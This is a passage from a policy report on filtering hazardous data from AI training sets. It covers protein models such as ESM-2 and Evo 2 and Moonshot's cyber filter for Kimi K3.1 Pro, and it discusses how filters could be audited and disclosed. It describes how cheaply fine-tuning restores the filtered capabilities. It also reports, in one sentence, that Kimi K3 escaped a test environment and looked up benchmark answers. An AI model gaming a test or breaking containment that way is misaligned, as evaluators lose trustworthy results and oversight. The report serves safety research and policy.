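Maiwald and colleagues think this is partly because the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best. They were much worse at predicting other viral families, so filtering had less knowledge to remove. This makes the average hard to interpret as a measure of safety. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss by 0.361 on human-infecting viruses outside the especially dangerous group, but by only 0.070 on the dangerous group, excluding influenza A, which the researchers tested separately.

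The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between model sizes could be chance. They also used only one model design, ESM-2, which is relatively weak on viruses. They stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers did, while the effect of filtering was still growing, so longer training would probably have made the effect larger.

### Undoing the filter for 80 dollars

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every model size, average performance at predicting hidden letters and mutation effects returned to the level of the unfiltered models. The most expensive recovery was for predicting hidden letters with the 3-billion-parameter model. It took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour, and used at most about 0.4% as much data as pretraining.

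The recovered model still scored below the unfiltered one on a few sets of mutation measurements, and its predictions for non-viral proteins got slightly worse. But when the researchers trained both models further on laboratory results, they performed almost identically.

The largest filtered model also regained some of its lost ability without any viral data. When the researchers trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. A filtered model may therefore regain some hazardous ability from ordinary scientific use.

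Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. They assume that the 17 hours of computing O'Brien and colleagues reported was the total for four fine-tuning runs, which puts one run at about $50. The comparison slightly understates how well the text filter held up, because its models still scored below the unfiltered model after fine-tuning, while in the protein experiment the average gap closed completely.

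Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also leaves out the cost of finding suitable data and working out how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that this could be the main cost for text. But most protein data is public and already labelled, and the records that make the filter accurate also make the removed material easy to find.

The shortage of expertise may not last either. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but does not block it, and that AI coding help could make the remaining technical work easier.

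The low cost of training a model this small also limits what any filter can achieve. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 3 billion parameters on 315 billion tokens takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or around $19,000 at the prices used above. Someone with the data and skill could train an unfiltered model for that amount, even if fine-tuning couldn't undo the filter. A large language model costs far more to train, so a durable filter would be much more useful there.

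### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

The protein results agree with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. The total fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance also rose with model size. Larger models learn more from each example, and the larger protein models did improve faster during fine-tuning, but this did not make up for how much more they had to recover.

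In the protein models, the data needed for recovery, as a share of pretraining data, grew with model size, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for text. Part of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the amount of pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, but if larger models get more, the share needed for recovery can fall even while the absolute amount rises.

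Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovering hidden-letter performance could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That seems possible, but the cost would have to grow enormously. It rose roughly three to six times between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and it was still under $80.

### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

At least two prominent open-weight models already use this kind of filter. One is Evo 2, a DNA model with versions of up to 40 billion parameters. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. They found that the model predicted these genomes poorly and that its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses. They also warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

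ESM3-open is a protein model. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, its developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

Two teams later tested the Evo 2 exclusion by fine-tuning the model's 7-billion-parameter version. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found only a modest recovery. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. Guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of about 4. On human viruses that weren't in the fine-tuning data, the median fell from 3.83 to 3.55. It was 3.73 for a comparison model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, and the difference between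 the two fine-tuned models wasn't statistically significant.

The fine-tuned model was also slightly better than chance at identifying antibody-escape mutations in a coronavirus it hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. Someone who wanted these predictions would do better with the specialised tool, although a general model might be useful for more tasks.

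Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a larger change. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's mutation score on human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an ESM-2 model trained on viral proteins. They also got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 by training a simple statistical tool on its internal activity. The original model therefore already contained some of the information, even though the usual test had detected almost none. But part of that information may have been superficial, because the same method scored about 0.10 with a text model never trained on DNA.

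Wei and colleagues also tested how far recovery spread between related viruses. Fine-tuning on some species for less than one hour on a single chip improved predictions for another species in the same genus. Predictions for species in other genera improved much less or not at all. Excluding a single dangerous species would therefore achieve little if its close relatives stayed available.

Neither team had an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against, so they couldn't tell how much of the exclusion's effect they had reversed. The protein experiments provide such a comparison for ESM-2, using models that differ only in their training data.

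Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to restrict access to the models or to the hazardous data. One of their results suggests that data restrictions could work. When they removed only some viral families, the models got worse mainly at those families and didn't make up the loss by learning from the remaining families. But restrictions would work best for data that isn't public yet. ESM-2, which learned from viral proteins, is already available to anyone. Biohub (2026) included ESMC, a newer family of protein models whose training data contained viruses, in its release of what it calls a "world model of protein biology".

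## Moonshot's cyber filter and what outsiders can check

The researchers who filtered protein data could measure the effect because they had pairs of models that differed only in their training data. Outsiders rarely have such a pair. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from part of the model's training, and it published the model's score on a hacking test with and without the removal. Few developers publish even that much, but nobody can work out the filter's accuracy from two scores, and no current disclosure rule requires Moonshot to report it.

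### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot trained the model much further after pretraining, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts.

As this training went on, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) commentary on the announcement, Moonshot traced the skill to security-related text in the mid-training data (which a model sees between pretraining and the final stages of training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

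Moonshot didn't apply this filter to K3's pretraining data, so it isn't a hazard filter in the strict sense. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what that data contained. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, notes that the model's documentation doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected and labelled them. If they included security manuals, K3.1 Pro has learned from those manuals too. Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when it began partway through training, so a filter that begins after pretraining is likely to be less effective than one applied from the start.

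*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reported that when Moonshot announced the model, it set itself the relative goal of not releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argued that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. It also had a more immediate reason to be careful, because a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities.

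### Two tasks out of 21

Moonshot used an internal test built from real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. Antipov (2026) explains in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It must then take control of the program in an isolated environment and retrieve hidden text. It has up to three attempts and no strict time limit.

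Moonshot ran the test on K3.1 Pro, on a version trained the same way but without the removal, and on K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds Moonshot's score for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek. The last column of the table is inferred from the scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
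| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place. That would be very unlikely if the test had, say, 200 tasks, so it probably had 21, or possibly 42 or 63. If it had 21, the removal reduced the number of tasks the model solved by two.

A gap this small could easily be due to chance. The two versions failed six tasks between them. If they were equally capable and those failures were split between them at random, they would differ by two or more tasks about two times in three. Both versions were given the same tasks, which should make their results more alike than this calculation assumes, but a single run of each can't show whether the gap is real. A larger test could, such as *ExploitGym*, a public benchmark of the same kind of skill with 898 tasks. A gap of 9.5 points there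 would be nearly six times its standard error.

Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with what the rest of the training added. The unfiltered version solved 12 more tasks than K3 and the released version solved 10 more, so five sixths of the improvement remained after Moonshot removed the security material.

Allowing three attempts also hides part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 90.5% would mean a 54% chance of success per attempt, and 81% would mean 43%. But someone attacking real software can keep trying. At those rates, they would need about 2.4 attempts on average instead of 1.8, which would barely slow them down.

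Antipov warns against reading 81% as the share of ordinary programs the model could break into, because Moonshot prepared the tasks and supplied hints. The test also leaves out most of what an attacker does, such as finding a way into a network and moving around it unnoticed. The filter could have had a larger or smaller effect on those skills.

The scores also don't measure precision or recall. Moonshot could have got the same 81% by removing every security document along with a lot of harmless code, or by missing half of the security documents. Moonshot says general coding ability held up, which rules out very large losses. But a general coding test might not detect a narrower loss, such as in a model's ability to explain a security patch.

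Still, the comparison was worth publishing, because readers would have learned nothing about the filter from a score of 81% alone. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same pair of numbers.

Moonshot's relative goal is easier to meet than it may sound. On this test, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's by one task, and the released model trails DeepSeek's by one. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the best models keep improving, so a company that always stays slightly behind them can release much more dangerous models each year. Moonshot's own score rose from 33.3% to 81% in roughly three months, with the filter in place.

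### Why attack skill is hard to filter

O'Brien and colleagues argued that filtering works better for specific facts than for behaviour. Hacking needs some specific facts, but much of it is a skill that a model can practise on harmless material.

According to *ExploitGym*, exploiting a flaw requires reasoning about how a program uses memory, adapting as the program runs, and making steady progress over a long task. Ordinary programmers need all of these skills to track down a crash. A developer who removed all the training data that teaches these skills would no longer have a useful coding model.

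Outside tests of K3 suggest the same. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributed the gap between K3 and leading closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations and recovery from setbacks. If that is right, removing security texts takes away knowledge that matters relatively little to the model's performance. The large improvement in the filtered K3.1 Pro would then come mostly from training on hundreds of kinds of unrelated tasks that taught it to persist.

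The facts a model needs are also easier to get in cybersecurity than in biology, because source code shows how a program works in readable form and a biological virus comes with nothing similar. Moonshot's test gives the model the source code, so it resembles the open-book test in which the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models did nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Real attackers often have the code too, because so much important software is open source.

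A model that attacks a program can also check whether the attack worked and try again, thousands of times if necessary. A developer can turn this loop into training, so the model can get better at exploitation without reading documents about it, and a filter that only removes documents wouldn't prevent that. Moonshot seems to have understood this, since it removed training tasks as well as text. Someone trying to grow a virus, by contrast, needs a laboratory and has to wait days for a result.

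People who defend software use much the same knowledge as those who attack it. Security teams write working exploits to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. When the score on Moonshot's test falls, defenders lose some of the same help as attackers, and the test can't measure the two losses separately. In biology, by contrast, a developer can at least try to keep vaccine research while removing methods for making a virus more dangerous, though filters so far have done this badly.

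Cyber filtering can still be useful. Rare techniques for attacking one particular kind of system may, like laboratory procedures, be described in only a few documents. But a developer should probably expect a smaller effect than in biology, and Moonshot's result is consistent with that.

### How outsiders test copyright filters

Researchers have three main sources of evidence about copyright systems: platforms' own transparency reports, public archives of takedown notices such as Lumen, and tests in which they upload files themselves. The tests are the most informative because the researchers choose the files and know the right answers.

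Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017) argued for such tests in *Black Box Tinkering*, on the grounds that disclosure alone can't make an automated system accountable. Outsiders may find the code too complicated to interpret, and a system that learns can change after its code is published. They argued that people should instead be free to feed the system inputs and observe its decisions. They tried this on Israeli hosting sites by uploading prepared files and sending removal notices, and found that the sites treated similar material inconsistently. The upload audit of Content ID applied the same idea on a larger scale.

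The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, now requires most of them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms define and calculate these indicators themselves, so the results may make the systems look more accurate than they are. The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits every year.

People can learn how a copyright filter works by tinkering with uploads, because they can see how it responds to each one. Nobody outside the company sees what a hazard filter did with a page, so outsiders have to look for the filter's effects in the finished model or persuade the developer to give them access.

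### Testing the finished model

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model. Moonshot AI offers the released version of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory. Most university groups couldn't run it, but a government institute or a security company could.

There doesn't seem to be a public independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability yet, though there are several of K3's. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July 2026 on a public benchmark called ExploitBench. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only a few evaluations. Their overall estimate was based on only 41 tasks, and NIST warned that it was less certain than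 the estimates for other models. They found K3 well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Irregular saw signs that the gap was shrinking on some long tasks.

Independent testers can use questions the developer had no chance to tune its filter to. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for its Mythos Preview model, but ExploitBench and *ExploitGym* have since filled that gap. Testers also have to check how a model gets its score. Constantin notes that in August K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

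Testers should fine-tune an open-weight model before drawing conclusions about it, because an attacker can do the same. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). The cybersecurity training used hacking competitions with hidden text to find, much like the tasks in Moonshot's test. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. Antipov points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to restore the skill Moonshot tried to weaken. Because some of that skill came from practice tasks, a few thousand similar tasks might be enough to restore it.

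All these tests measure what the model can do, so they can't show the filter's error rates. A model may answer correctly because the filter missed a document or because the model inferred the answer from harmless ones. Comparing the model with a matching unfiltered one helps a lot with this problem, and O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered models.

Moonshot must have had such a pair, because it tested both versions. Publishing the unfiltered one would defeat the purpose of filtering, but Moonshot could let a few outside researchers use both through its servers. This would require no extra training, and the researchers could run a proper test with hundreds of tasks, including defensive ones.

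### Testing the filter directly

To measure precision and recall, someone has to see the filter's decisions. The simplest way to allow this is for the developer to publish the filter. Because the *Deep Ignorance* code is public, a microbiologist can apply the same method to a thousand textbook chapters and count how many it would remove, without seeing any hazardous documents.

Developers who want to keep their filter private could let an auditor plant test documents in its input. This would be the nearest thing to an upload test:

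1. The auditor collects documents and labels them before the filter sees them. Some are hazardous or close stand-ins, and others are harmless documents from neighbouring fields.
2. The developer mixes them into the raw data, without knowing which they are, and runs the filter as usual.
3. The auditor checks which of the planted documents the filter removed.
4. The developer deletes the rest before training begins.

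An auditor can measure the filter's recall by planting hazardous documents. A random sample of the kept documents can hardly measure it, because so few of them are hazardous. If the auditor plants 300 hazardous documents and the filter catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of documents like those, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% would take about 3,000. A thousand harmless documents from one field would be enough to estimate the false positive rate for that field to within about three percentage points.

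The result holds only for documents like the planted ones, so a useful set would include translations, summaries, specialist shorthand and long forum threads. Nobody has properly tested a hazard filter on these. The developer must not be able to recognise the planted documents, for example by noticing that they all arrived on the same day or are missing from public copies of the web. The auditor also needs some assurance that the developer used the same filter and threshold on the real data.

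No developer appears to have published an audit like this. It would cost little compared with training a large model, and the hardest part would probably be assembling the hazardous documents safely.

Outsiders could also plant pages on the public web without the developer's help and test whether the finished model had learned them. Copyright researchers tried something similar in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024). They inserted made-up sequences of text into the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to find out whether authors could later prove that a developer had used their work. Medium-length sequences repeated 100 times could not be detected. Longer sequences repeated many more times could, but not reliably. Given one sequence the model had seen and one it hadn't, the best test identified the seen one only about three times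 in four.

To test a hazard filter this way, a researcher would need two sets of pages with invented facts, one on a plainly harmless subject and the other in language close to hazardous biology. If the model learned only the first set, the filter probably removed the second. But the developer's other filters might treat many copies of a page as spam, and filling the web with invented biology would mislead people.

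### Proving what a model was trained on

Even after a good audit of a filter, the developer could train on different data. This might happen by accident, if a team adds a dataset late and forgets to filter it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to close this gap. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, its order, and copies of the model saved along the way. The developer gives a verifier a hash of this record, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The verifier then picks some stretches of training, repeats them and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next.

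The paper also describes a check that takes less computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so each saved copy of the model should do slightly better on the data the developer lists as used just before that save. If it doesn't, the developer may have listed data that was never used.

Together, these checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but small additions are harder to find than large ones. If a developer hides hazardous documents in a single stretch of the training run and a verifier repeats 1% of the run, the verifier has only a 1% chance of choosing that stretch. This matters for hazard filters because a few thousand documents out of a billion may be enough to teach a model something dangerous. The verifier also has to see the training data, which developers usually want to keep private.

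Cryptographers have since worked on proofs that reveal nothing about the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) proved that a model came from a committed dataset without revealing either. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second, but producing it took around 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the *Deep Ignorance* models are about 700 times larger than that network.

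Special hardware may be more practical. Some data-centre chips can run a program in a sealed area that even their owner can't look into, and then sign a statement of which program ran on which data. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of hardware to run safety tests without showing the auditor the model or the developer the test questions. A filter audit could work the same way. The filter and the auditor's labelled documents would go in, and only the error counts would come out. But everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into sealed areas of this kind.

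A simpler use of hashes would help. Before an audit, the developer could give the auditor a hash of the complete list of removed documents. The auditor would then choose 1,000 of the documents at random and ask to read them. The developer couldn't replace an embarrassing one without changing the hash.

Proofs of this kind show which documents a developer used, but people still have to read and label a sample to determine whether those documents were hazardous.

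### What the disclosure rules ask for

Several recent rules make developers describe their training data. None of them clearly requires a filter's error rates.

| Rule | What it asks for that touches on filtering | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training data | A general description of measures to remove illegal content | The public |
| EU technical documentation | Where the data came from and how the developer curated it, including filtering | Regulators, on request |
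| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | The public |
| White House accord | An outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not yet clear |

The European Commission published its template for the public summary in July 2025, under the EU's AI Act. Developers must list their main sources of data, including the most heavily used web domains, and explain how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs. The section on removal covers only content that is illegal in the EU, such as images of child abuse. A virology paper is legal, so a developer could complete the template without mentioning its hazard filter.

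The technical documentation covers more, because the AI Act lists filtering among the methods that developers should describe there. An official who read that a developer had filtered out weapons biology could ask how often the filter was wrong. But the law doesn't explicitly require the developer to have measured this, and the public wouldn't see the answer. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

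AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to tell the public what they filtered. A developer that filtered its data must say that it modified the data and why. But the law requires only a high-level summary, and one sentence about removing harmful content for safety would probably satisfy it. Readers could learn that a filter existed without learning whether it removed 1% of the biology data or half of it.

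Auditors could in principle find out much more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is voluntary and doesn't include Moonshot or DeepSeek. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors start. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own procedures could confirm, without testing any documents, that the company ran a filter.

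The EU's Digital Services Act requires video platforms to estimate how often their software wrongly removes a clip, but European law doesn't require AI developers to estimate how often their software wrongly removes a scientific paper. One reason is that lawmakers wrote the training-data rules mainly with copyright and privacy in mind, so they focused on what data developers had used, and hardly anyone was asking about the data they had filtered out.

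A requirement to publish error rates would have to specify how to measure them. Otherwise, a developer could choose an easy test set, as the gap between Anthropic's synthetic test and its finished models shows. The most useful numbers would be recall on planted documents, including reworded and translated ones, and the false-positive rate in each neighbouring field.

### Auditing a list that nobody can publish

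Publishing a list of everything a hazard filter removed would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon find hazardous documents, whereas publishing the title of a song YouTube blocked does no harm. Most of the documents on the list would be harmless because these filters have low precision, but the list would still be far shorter than the web. In the billion-document example, about one document in 106 on the list would be hazardous, compared with one in 10,000 in the full set.

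Publishing the exact rules causes a similar problem. A list of technical terms shows which ones experts consider most worrying, and anyone with the classifier can run it on public papers and read those with the highest scores. A better classifier would be more useful for this. *Deep Ignorance* could publish its code at fairly low risk because its target was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A developer whose classifier learned from genuinely dangerous documents has a much better reason to keep it private.

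Copyright archives have had a mild version of this problem. A takedown notice lists the addresses of pirated films, so an archive of notices is also a directory of pirated films. Lumen responded by hiding the full addresses from casual visitors and giving researchers wider access. That works when a leak would, at worst, let someone watch a film for free. A single leak of weapons knowledge could do serious harm, so access would have to be limited to far fewer people.

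Lists of child-abuse images offer a closer precedent. Platforms match uploads against fingerprints of known images, and nobody can publish the images to prove that the list is accurate. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that maintains one of the main lists, had an outside company review more than 500,000 images and videos behind its list. The reviewers confirmed 99.99% of them, so the public learned the error rate without seeing the material. That figure is equivalent to precision, the share of listed items that belong on the list. The review could not measure how many images the list is missing.

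A hazard filter could have the same kind of audit. A few biologists or security experts with clearance would read a sample of the removed documents in a secure room, plant hazardous documents in the filter's input to measure recall, and publish the totals. They would probably disagree with each other more often than people reviewing images of abuse do, so they should also publish how often they disagreed.

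Even totals can reveal where a filter is weak. If an auditor reports that a filter missed 40% of the hazardous documents in one language, people may start asking the model for hazardous information in that language. A developer that learns this before training can fix the filter, and the auditor can publish the number afterward. If the model's weights are already public, the weakness will stay in every copy, so the auditor might publish only the overall rate and tell just the developer and the government which language is affected.

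Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to weapons. A detailed account of the data could help copyright holders sue them, and a high false-positive rate would be embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason explains a refusal to publish. But very few of these reasons apply to the false-positive rate on ordinary microbiology textbooks. A developer could measure that rate in an afternoon, and publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.
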